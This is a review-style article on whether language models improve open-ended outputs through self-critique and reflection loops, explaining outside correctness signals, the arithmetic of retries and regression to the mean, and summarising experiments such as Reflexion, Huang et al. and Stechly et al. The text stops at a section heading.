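# Does Self-Critique Improve Language Model Outputs on Open-Ended Tasks Without External Correctness Signals?

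## What a reflection loop is and what counts as an outside signal

In a reflection loop, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, once or several times. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, and only its input changes. When revising, the model works from the task, its draft and its comments on that draft. Researchers also call the procedure self-correction, self-refinement or reflection.

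*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete run of a reflection loop on a school arithmetic problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not attend her party. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, first subtracted the four friends who would not attend, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75 and got nine bags and $18. The researchers then told it, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replied that it had been wrong to assume 0.75 bags per invited guest, multiplied 16 by 0.75, and got 12 bags and $24. When they asked for an improved answer, it repeated $24, which is correct.

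The answer key shows that the second answer is better than the first, but not why. The draft was wrong because it allowed for the absent guests twice, once by removing four people and again by using 0.75 bags per invited guest. The model identified the 0.75 figure as the mistake, although the problem itself states it, and still reached the right number.

Now suppose the task had been a letter of complaint or a summary of a long document. With no answer key, a confident critique followed by a fluent rewrite looks much the same whether or not the text got better. Does a second draft improve on the first when nothing outside the model shows what was wrong with it? If it does, is that because the model found and fixed a fault, or only because it tried again?

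### Two designs from 2023

Most current loops descend from two designs that appeared in March 2023. In one of them, Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback. The last two steps can repeat. The method needs no extra training and no second model. Its premise is that a model can often give useful comments on its first draft even when that draft isn't the best it can produce. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call the three steps initial response generation, feedback and refinement in their critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024).

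Reflexion is a design for trial and error. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, wanted agents (programs in which a model takes actions as well as writing text) to learn from failed attempts without the expense of retraining. Their loop has four parts:

1. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task and leaves a record τ of what it did and what happened.
2. An evaluator M turns that record into a score, r = M(τ).
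3. A reflecting model reads the record and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try next.
4. A memory holds the latest notes, usually one to three of them, and the actor sees them when it starts the task again.

The loop runs until the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

One of their printed runs comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial it found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2, twice tried to use a lamp that was not there, and failed the task. In its note the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial the agent went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. It ignored the advice about the order but benefited from knowing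 the lamp's location.

A Self-Refine loop edits an existing draft, whereas a Reflexion agent discards its attempt and starts over with a written note. Reflexion also needs a score from some source, while Self-Refine can work without one. Reflexion's design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-automation agent with the same evaluator and written reflections, and a memory of at most three notes, but its evaluator scores after every action.

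### Three kinds of task

Whether a score is available depends a lot on the task. A closed-ended task has one correct answer or a decisive test. Examples include Christina's gift bags and a programming exercise that comes with unit tests, which are small checks that run the code and compare its output with the expected one.

An open-ended task, such as writing a letter of complaint, has many acceptable outputs and no single answer to compare them with. Two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad one may have the wrong tone, put its points in a poor order or leave out something important.

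Rule-constrained generation lies in between. It is open-ended because many different outputs would be acceptable, but each must obey explicit rules that someone can check afterwards. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) uses such a task, writing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. Its best-known item says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. Most people want to answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. A valid new item must have a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer that people can reach with some thought, and it must not copy a published item.

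Some rules are easier to check than others. One Self-Refine task asks for text that uses every word on a given list, which anyone can check by looking for the words. Deciding whether a wrong answer is tempting, by contrast, takes judgement. Kamoi and colleagues treat tasks like the word-list one as a separate category, because a model can check its draft almost as reliably as an external tool could. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that self-critique improves letters or summaries, even though all three tasks are open-ended.

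### A ladder of outside signals

An outside signal is any information about correctness that the model did not produce itself. Without one, the model revises using only the task and its own earlier text. Huang and colleagues named this setting intrinsic self-correction, and most later papers use their term.

"Self" is often used more loosely. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) allow it to include teacher models, verifiers and critics, so long as the process runs without continuing human help. That is a reasonable way to describe an automated system, but it doesn't help decide whether a model can find its own mistakes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) separate correction with outside feedback from correction without it, because a gain obtained with outside feedback does not show that the model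 could have recognised the error alone.

Outside signals vary in how much they reveal. Suppose a model has to write a new trick question and submits this one: "A pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together. The notebook costs $2.00 more than the pen. How much is the pen?" The arithmetic works, but the question isn't new, because it is the well-known bat-and-ball problem with different items and prices. The table shows what the model might receive before it revises.

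| Signal | What the model learns | In the case of the pen and the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new | "Review your item and improve it." |
| Failure flag | That the output failed | "This item failed." |
| List of criteria | What a good output must satisfy | "An item must be new, tempting and have one right answer." |
| Exact fault | What is wrong with this output | "This is the bat-and-ball problem with other objects." |
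| Right answer | An output that would pass | An approved item |

The order is rough because a failure flag indicates that something is wrong but not what the standard is, while a list of criteria gives the standard but leaves the model to judge whether its draft meets it. Experiments often combine the two. A list of criteria counts as a signal only if the first prompt left it out, since otherwise the model already had it.

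A failure flag gives more information when fewer answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, it reveals the right answer. With five options, it eliminates one. For an open-ended text, it rules out only one of countless possible versions. In one Reflexion run, the model was asked which profession two writers shared. It answered "novelist and screenwriter", was told this was incorrect, and then answered "novelist". Dropping one of the two professions was an obvious second guess, but a model told only that the letter it wrote failed has no comparably obvious change to try.

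The middle of the ladder matters most for open-ended work, because a standard is usually easier to supply there than an answer. *RefineBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, with checklists for scoring responses. Models revise their responses either alone (self-refinement) or with feedback (guided refinement). Both conditions use the same problems and checklists, so comparing them shows what the feedback contributes.

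Some cases are hard to classify. For programming tasks, the Reflexion model writes up to six unit tests, and the computer runs the draft program against them. Shinn and colleagues list this under self-evaluation, while Kamoi and colleagues list it under external tools. The second reading is closer to the definition. The model may write bad tests that pass a wrong program or fail a right one, but running the program gives information that rereading it could not guarantee. The household tasks contain a clearer case. One version of the evaluator there is a handwritten rule that calls for reflection if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. Because the researchers supplied the rule, the model receives an outside signal, in the form of a crude failure flag. Criticism from a different language model is also an outside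 signal, whatever its quality.

### How a signal gets in unnoticed

Outside signals usually enter a self-correction study through the procedure around the model, where readers may overlook them. These signals are smaller than the right answer itself, which few researchers would give a model and still call the result self-correction.

The rule for stopping a reflection loop can introduce an outside signal. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion and another early method, RCI, used the known answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its draft was wrong. The model never saw the answer, but its score could not fall, because right answers were never revised. Without this rule, the model must decide for itself whether to leave a draft alone, which Huang and colleagues regard as the central issue. They add that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask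 the model. That objection is less damaging to Reflexion as a method for agents than as evidence of self-correction, because games and compilers do report failure, and Shinn and colleagues set out to use such reports.

Retrying only the failures has the same effect. In the trick-question experiment, each session begins with four items. An automatic check picks out the invalid ones, and the model explains why each failed, writes itself some advice, and tries again. Weatherhead and colleagues compute the final pass rate as the number of items valid at first plus the number valid on the retry, divided by four. Valid items are never revised, so again the rate cannot drop. The model also knows that the items it is explaining failed, so this is revision with a failure flag, even though the model writes the critique and advice itself. Weatherhead and colleagues are open about this, and they also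 measure whether the new item breaks the same rule as the old one, which does not depend on the pass rate.

A revision loop can also bring in outside information when its later prompts state a requirement that the first prompt left out. Huang and colleagues found that in Self-Refine's word-list task, the prompt for the first draft did not clearly say that every word had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked for the missing words. A better second draft might therefore come from the critique or merely from the added instruction. Kamoi and colleagues describe the same problem in work on harmful text, where only the revision prompt asked for a harmless reply. Both groups recommend putting as much effort into the first prompt as into the second. A loop with the rules built in may still be useful to someone who wants better text from a careless request, and Kamoi and colleagues treat that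 as a legitimate but separate question. Answering it requires comparing the loop with other ways of getting good text, such as writing the rules into the request.

An instruction to "find problems", like the one in the gift-bag run, is a borderline case because it implies that problems exist. But if every draft, right or wrong, gets the same instruction, it carries no information about any particular draft and so is not an outside signal. It may still push a model to change something that was fine. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings to see whether a better prompt would help, including one that told the model the answer might be correct or incorrect.

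### Detection and repair

The loop uses two abilities. Detection is recognising that an output has a fault and identifying it. Repair is producing a version without that fault once it is known. The hope behind unaided revision is that detection is easier than repair, or at least easier than writing a faultless draft in the first place, just as proofreaders catch errors they might have made themselves. Without such a difference in difficulty, it is hard to answer the question Huang and colleagues raise: if a model can correct its answer, why did it not give the correct one to begin with?

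Some loops don't let an observer distinguish detection from repair. Stav and colleagues use a two-step version for some tasks, in which the model rereads its answer and revises it, and a three-step version for others, in which it writes a critique before revising. In the two-step version, the only evidence of detection is the change itself. The three-step version also produces a critique to inspect, though the gift-bag run suggests that the critique may not be what caused the change. A cleaner way to test repair is to give the model the exact fault and see whether it can remove it. To test detection, a researcher can ask the model only to identify the fault and compare its reply with what a person found.

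Someone who relies on a model's second draft needs to know whether the model is weak at detecting faults or at repairing them, because the precautions differ. If the model misses a fault, the fault remains in a draft that now looks checked. A checklist or a human reader would be a better safeguard than further rounds with the same model. If the model detects the fault but repairs it badly, the critique is more useful than the rewrite, and it makes sense to read the comments and fix the text by hand. A false alarm is also a failure of detection, and it can lead the model to spoil a good paragraph that nobody had asked it to change.

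## How a second attempt can raise a score by chance

A second draft can be better by chance, even when the model has not identified or deliberately fixed any errors. If a study had a model rewrite only its wrong answers, even random rewrites would correct some of them, and the score would rise.

### The arithmetic of one revision

Let a be the share of outputs that are right at first. The retention rate k is the share of those right outputs that are still right after revision. The recovery rate r is the share of failed outputs that are right after revision. After one round, the share of right outputs is

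a′ = ak + (1 − a)r

Here ak counts the outputs that stayed right, and (1 − a)r counts those that became right. Subtracting a from both sides leaves a change of (1 − a)r − a(1 − k), so the score rises only when

(1 − a)r > a(1 − k)

In words, the model has to rescue more outputs than it spoils.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, and that on the second attempt the model keeps 90% of the right answers (k = 0.90) and corrects 15% of the wrong ones (r = 0.15). It changes 6 of the 60 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 6 of the 40 wrong ones. Twelve answers have changed, but the number of right answers is still 60. Someone who saw only the six corrections, each with a plausible critique, would think highly of the method.

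Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its second attempt spoils 10% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones. If it starts with 40 right answers, it loses 4, gains 9 and ends with 45. If it starts with 80, it loses 8, gains 3 and ends with 75. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reflection helps merely because one began with weaker drafts.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they asked people and language models to rate how positive film reviews were, from 1 to 10, and then to reconsider a rating. The models mostly made each other's ratings worse but improved most of the people's ratings. The people's initial ratings were less accurate, with an average squared error of 2.43, compared with 1.59 to 2.01 for the models. Tao and colleagues think the models were simply moving every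 rating towards their own usual answers, which helps when the original rating is less accurate than those answers.

If k and r stay the same from round to round, the score moves towards the level at which rescues and losses cancel out. Setting a′ equal to a gives that level:

a = r / (1 − k + r)

In the example it is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, which is why the total did not move. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from 60% by k − r, here 0.75, so a model starting at 40% goes to 45%, then to about 49%, and keeps rising towards 60%. The starting score affects how long this takes but not the score the model approaches.

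Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. They measured k and r in a single round and used them to predict the scores over five rounds, which closely matched the actual scores. Their revision prompt only asked the question again. Since scores can climb and then level off without any critique, that pattern is not evidence that critiques contributed.

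High retention of right answers isn't enough to show that a model can identify which answers are right. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones, it gets 60 right on average. If it answers them all again without using its first answers, it again averages 60. On average, 75% of the answers that were right the first time are right again, while only 37.5% of the wrong ones become right. The rates differ because most of the first right answers were to easy questions, which the model is likely to get right again.

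### Retrying only the failures

Suppose a model writes four trick questions, each with a 20% chance of being valid. On average, 0.8 are valid. A checker flags the failures and the model replaces them, with the same 20% chance each time. Replacing the 3.2 expected failures adds an average of 0.64 valid questions, bringing the total to 1.44. The expected share of valid questions rises from 20% to 36%, although the model hasn't become any better at writing them. Another round would raise it to almost 49%.

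In about half of such sessions, at least one item goes from invalid to valid. When successes are left alone, k = 1 and the formula becomes a′ = a + (1 − a)r, which cannot be lower than a. This holds whatever the model writes between attempts, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Weatherhead and colleagues' trick-question experiment has this structure, so the benchmark for a reflection loop there is the score after an ordinary retry, not the first-attempt score.

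Telling a model which of its answers are wrong can raise its score even when it corrects fewer of them than random guessing would. Tao and colleagues told five models, none newer than early 2025, whether each of their answers to four-option mathematics questions was right or wrong. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, went from 77.6% to 81.6% but corrected only 16.8% of the answers flagged as wrong. If it had crossed out the rejected option and picked one of the other three at random, it would have corrected about a third of them and reached about 85%. Its score still rose because it corrected a few wrong answers and kept nearly all its right ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) corrected more flagged answers than guessing would have.

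### Regression to the mean

Letters and summaries usually have no checker to flag failures, so researchers may have a person or a language model score the drafts, then send the lowest-scoring ones back for revision. Each score reflects the draft's quality plus some error. The lowest-scoring drafts tend to be both weaker than average and judged too harshly. A revised draft gets a new score with a new error, which on average is less harsh. Its score therefore tends to rise even if the revision did nothing useful, an effect called regression to the mean.

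The size of the effect depends on how noisy the judge is. Let M be the average score of all drafts and x the first score of one of them. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a new version of the same quality can expect

M + ρ(x − M)

If the average score is 6 out of 10 and half the variation is noise, drafts that scored 4 will score 5 on average next time, even if the text is no better.

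Chance raises the score further when a loop keeps whichever version scores higher. If two versions are equally good and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point, the higher score will overstate their quality by 0.56 points on average.

Scoring the weak drafts a second time without revising them is a sensible check, but it can underestimate how much scores rise by chance when the judge is a language model. The judge may repeat a scoring error when given the same text again, whereas rewriting the text can change the error. Comparing the revisions with fresh drafts for the same tasks is a better check.

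Model judges can be unreliable enough for this to matter. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested a strong model judge on pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed a known fault. The judge preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of pairs from a small model but only 54.6% of pairs from a larger one. Some of that error may come from a consistent preference for a certain style, which repeated scoring would not average out.

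Selection has the same effect on pass-or-fail tasks. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gathered 290 cases in which a small model had failed all eight attempts at a programming exercise. Four more attempts per case, with no information about the failures, solved 26 of them.

### Controls that separate repair from luck

Several controls can help to tell a real repair from a lucky one, though they answer different questions.

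- A plain retry gives the model the same flags and the same number of new attempts, but no critique. If reflection does no better, the critique has added nothing to the retry. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) includes this control for graph colouring, planning and a number puzzle, with a reliable checker deciding when to stop. Asking the same question over and over produced gains comparable to those from feedback about the errors.
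- An equal-cost baseline spends the tokens used for reflection on fresh attempts instead. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times, so, as Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, argues, its fair rival is seven independent attempts. This control shows whether reflection is worth its price. A loop may repair real faults and still lose.
- The rate of repeating the same fault shows whether a model that fails again has at least avoided its earlier mistake. Weatherhead and colleagues measured it for their trick questions. The chance benchmark is the sum of the squared shares of each kind of fault. If one kind makes up 70% of failures and three others 10% each, two unrelated failures will match 52% of the time, so a repeat rate of 52% would be no sign of stubbornness, or of learning.
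- Revision rates for wrong and right answers show whether the model can tell them apart. Tao and colleagues found that models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on the mathematics questions, but only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on the film ratings. A ratio somewhat above 1 proves little, because fresh answers to hard questions vary more anyway. The rates can also reveal that no revision took place. In Mirzaei's tests, the smallest model judged itself correct every time, so its Reflexion loop never made a second attempt.
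- An irrelevant critique replaces the real one while the rest of the loop stays the same. If the score doesn't change, the content of the critique was not what helped. The replacement should match the original in length and layout, since these can affect the result too.

### Removing or replacing the critique

Researchers have compared revision with and without a critique for years. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared rewrites based on an answer and a critique with rewrites based on the answer alone, and with the best of eight new answers. Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison for harmful replies in their work on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles.

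The best test with an irrelevant substitute is İşcan's, which used 290 programming cases. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, made four new attempts at each exercise under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the ordinary tests and hidden ones.

| What the model saw besides the exercise | Cases solved out of 290 |
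|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |

The generic advice had the same layout and number of bullet points as the list of failed tests, but contained nothing about the exercise. Replacing it with the real test results raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 26, so the content of the feedback did matter. Of the cases solved under only one condition, 22 were solved with the real results and 7 with the generic advice, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

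Yet the real test results only brought the models back to where they would have been with no information. The most likely explanation is that seeing the failed program made the models stick with a bad approach, and the test results made them less likely to do so. A follow-up that gave only the instruction to write a corrected, different solution showed no clear effect, so the instruction probably didn't cause the drop. The longer prompt might have, because İşcan equalised the number of attempts but not the length of the input. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the advantage of real results over generic advice reversed. The feedback also came from running the program, not from the model's own critique, which would normally be less reliable.

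İşcan's later experiment gave even less evidence that the content of the error feedback helps. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used 40 hard programming cases and counted only the ordinary tests. Models solved 10 cases with prompts based on their real errors and 12 with prompts of the same form but no error content. A small add-on to the model, trained on real pairs of failed programs and errors, led to 8 solved cases, the same number as without the add-on. An add-on trained on errors shuffled between exercises led to 10. These numbers are too small to show that removing or shuffling the error content helped, or even that it made no difference.

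In mathematics, a model's own critique has shown a small benefit. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had models write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and took the most common final answer. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with a vote among its eight original solutions, 55.6% with the loop without critique, and 58.0% with the full loop. Critique accounted for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. The rest came from rewriting, which also gave the model far more text in which to work out an answer than the vote did. Across two models and five sets of problems, critique added between 0 and 6.7 points.

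Such tests are useful only if the model's starting score leaves room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models on relevant critiques, on critiques of unrelated problems, or on one fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. All three models scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on school arithmetic, but the original model had already scored 85.3% before this training, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the content of the critiques mattered. *SRPO* (2026) describes a more detailed set of substitutes for relevant feedback, for the same purpose, including a reflection on another problem, the right reflection with its words shuffled, and a bare statement that the previous attempt was correct or incorrect.

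Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the feedback instead of replacing it. They had a model plant a fault in good answers to difficult user requests, for instance by naming the wrong software library, and then had a large and a small model try to improve the answers. The large model fixed 86.3% of them even without feedback about the fault, and 95.6% with it. Feedback made much more difference for the small model, raising the share from 42.7% to 77.9%.

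There is less evidence for tasks without a single right answer. In qualitative coding, where researchers label passages of text by theme, *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) separates the effect of an extra pass from the effect of a particular kind of critique. On one dataset, the match rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 23.6% to 32.3% after a plain extra pass. It reached 44.4% when the model reviewed its labels from a theoretical perspective and 46.9% when it used an applied one. The extra pass cannot explain all of that gain. But the perspectives may have helped by specifying what to look for, in which case a better first prompt might have produced some of the same benefit.

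Self-critique did less well in translation. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models translate sentences from parliamentary records, criticise their translations and revise them. The average score on an automatic quality measure fell from 83.46 to 81.40, with declines for six of the seven models. When the models produced a second version without any feedback, the score rose by 0.39 points on a smaller set of 2,700 examples. Liu and colleagues also took feedback from the same models and from others and rewrote it in two versions, one with little supporting detail and one with much, keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. Translations revised with the less detailed version scored higher for every model and in every language direction, averaging 83.30 against 80.67. No human readers checked the translations, so the evidence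 that self-critique made them worse comes only from an automatic measure.

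## Reflection on tasks with unit tests or exact answers

Researchers have tested reflection loops mostly on closed-ended tasks, because they can count the right answers before and after revision. The first studies reported large gains. How much self-critique contributed to those gains depends on what information the model received between attempts.

### What the early models learned before retrying

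Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests, saw each draft's results on them between attempts, and stopped once a draft passed. It did not have access to the tests used for scoring.

The method therefore depended on the quality of those tests. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Shinn and colleagues report that the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop submitted them without further checks. On HumanEval, 40% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms less harmful than wrong programs that pass, since the model may identify the test as faulty and keep its program.

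Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of the tests and the written reflection separately, using 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust. A single attempt solved 60%. Tests without reflection left the score at 60%, reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, and the two together raised it to 68%. That gain is only four programs, but it is some evidence that reflection helps, because tests alone didn't raise the score. The 52% is an early measurement of something close to unaided revision. Their explanation for the drop from 60% is that the model couldn't identify when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and made the program worse.

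HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the agent learned whether its answer matched the known one, and it retried only the questions it had failed. When GPT-4 was given the relevant passages, its accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80%. Luck is unlikely to explain the gain, because agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had first failed. The agent that wrote reflections also scored 8 percentage points higher than a version that saw only the record of its latest attempt.

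The household tasks had a similar control. Both the Reflexion agent and an ordinary one started again whenever the handwritten rule detected trouble. The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, while the ordinary agent stopped improving after about six. Reflection with a failure flag worked well here, but not in every environment. In a simulated online shop, the agent wrote unhelpful notes and showed no sign of improvement after four trials, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment.

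Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave their models much more information. They asked nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each wrong answer, the model was given its own solution and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the error, a worked solution, instructions and general advice. They then used find-and-replace to blank out the answers' letters and text in these reflections, and the model tried again with one or more of the reflections. A control agent was told only that its answer was wrong.

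| What GPT-4 had for its second attempt | Score after the retry |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 78.6% |
| Notice that it had been wrong | 82.7% |
| General advice | 84.0% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% |
| Worked solution, answers blanked out | 92.5% |
| All reflections, answers left in | 97.1% |

The models retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so no score could fall. The reported significance (p < 0.001 for every kind of reflection) is therefore less impressive than it looks, because 13 lucky corrections among 1,000 questions would have been enough to reach it.

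The notice of failure is a better baseline than the first attempt. General advice added 1.3 points to that baseline, and the worked solution added 9.8. But the model was shown the right answer when it wrote that solution, and blanking out the answer's letter does not remove the steps that lead to it. Renze and Guven acknowledge this indirect leak. The notice alone corrected 41 of GPT-4's 214 wrong answers, or 19%, which is fewer than guessing among the remaining options would have corrected. GPT-4 may not have been able to rule out its first choice, because the retry prompt printed in the paper doesn't repeat the rejected answer.

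### Taking the answer key away

Huang and colleagues ran reflection loops of up to two rounds on questions where earlier papers had reported gains. In one condition they used the known answer to decide when to stop, and in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. Besides HotpotQA, they used GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

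| Model and task | First answer | Known answer decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Even the gains with the answer key may have little to do with critique. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four have a 50% chance of including the right one. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would have reached 91%, well above its actual 85.5%.

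Without the answer key, the models lost points by changing right answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it switched, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones. The loss on CommonSenseQA was far larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

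The wording of that request explains part of the loss in accuracy. When GPT-4-Turbo was asked to assume that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.0% on CommonSenseQA. With 200 questions in each test, those drops amount to three answers and two, which is compatible with no effect. Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K with the same neutral wording, and its losses were also large with two other wordings. The experiments therefore show clear harm for the weaker models and for GPT-4 on arithmetic, but little more than an absence of benefit for GPT-4-Turbo.

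In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) also withheld all outside feedback and got mixed results. Reflection raised scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and lowered them on HotpotQA. It helped most when questions were hard and first answers were less likely to be right. By the revision formula, a low starting score makes any second attempt more likely to help, so this pattern doesn't show that the critiques were better on hard questions.

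### Puzzles with a reliable checker

Checking an arithmetic answer often means solving the problem again, but some puzzles have solutions that are hard to find and easy to verify. If self-critique fails on arithmetic only because checking is hard, it should do better on these puzzles.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four such tasks, with 100 instances of each. In the Game of 24, the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour each point in a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it is to find a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the actions renamed. Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 or a program that makes no mistakes checked the solutions.

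| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program gives pass or fail | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, although checking one only requires comparing the colours at each end of every link. Its critiques cited links that did not exist and misstated the colours of points. After GPT-4 rejected a correct colouring, the loop continued and usually ended with a worse one. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

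Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of good plans there, and checking its own work raised its score from 40% to 55%. It solved 87% of the problems when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan had failed and 72% with 25 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits three of their tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score by 27 points.

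Fresh attempts also needed the checker to raise scores. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 solutions instead of letting the checker pick one, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, about the same as after one attempt.

### Repairing a program or starting again

Unit tests are a checker of this kind, so when a program fails, the choice is between repairing it and writing a new one. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two on Python exercises. The model wrote n programs, was given the error messages for those that failed, and produced m explanations with repairs for each failed program. They compared the resulting programs, up to n + nm in total, with the same number of fresh ones.

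Repair helped more when GPT-4 wrote many first drafts than when it repaired a few drafts many times. On 300 exercises from the APPS collection, it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, for a total of 20. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, for a total of 22, the ratio was 0.97. Olausson and colleagues think a wider range of first drafts makes it more likely that one is nearly right. The best overall ratios were modest, about 1.08 for GPT-4 on these exercises and 1.10 for the smaller Code Llama on HumanEval, but GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% over fresh sampling on the hardest exercises.

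Replacing GPT-4's explanations of the bugs with ones from human programmers helped more, raising the share of repaired programs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%. In both cases the tests had already established that the program was wrong, so GPT-4 was limited by its ability to explain why. Detection can therefore limit a loop even when the model is told that its output failed.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found another drawback of repair in small models. Three Qwen coding models had up to eight retries at each of 378 Python exercises. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% when it started afresh each time. It solved 68.8% when it was shown its failed program, whether with a bare notice of failure, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault first. When models were shown the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical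 to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

Adding the test results made no measurable difference compared with only telling the model that its program had failed. In İşcan's experiment, by contrast, other very small models did better with real results than with generic advice. The harm from seeing the failed program shrinks as models improve. At 7 billion parameters, all four of Verma's conditions scored between 80.2% and 82.8%, with no reliable difference between fresh attempts and the rest. Verma attributes this to better models producing failed programs that are better starting points. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Among four models tested on HumanEval, repair matched or beat fresh attempts for all except one with 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. So when real test results are available, repair can be a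 better choice than a fresh attempt for a capable model.

### Seven methods at equal cost

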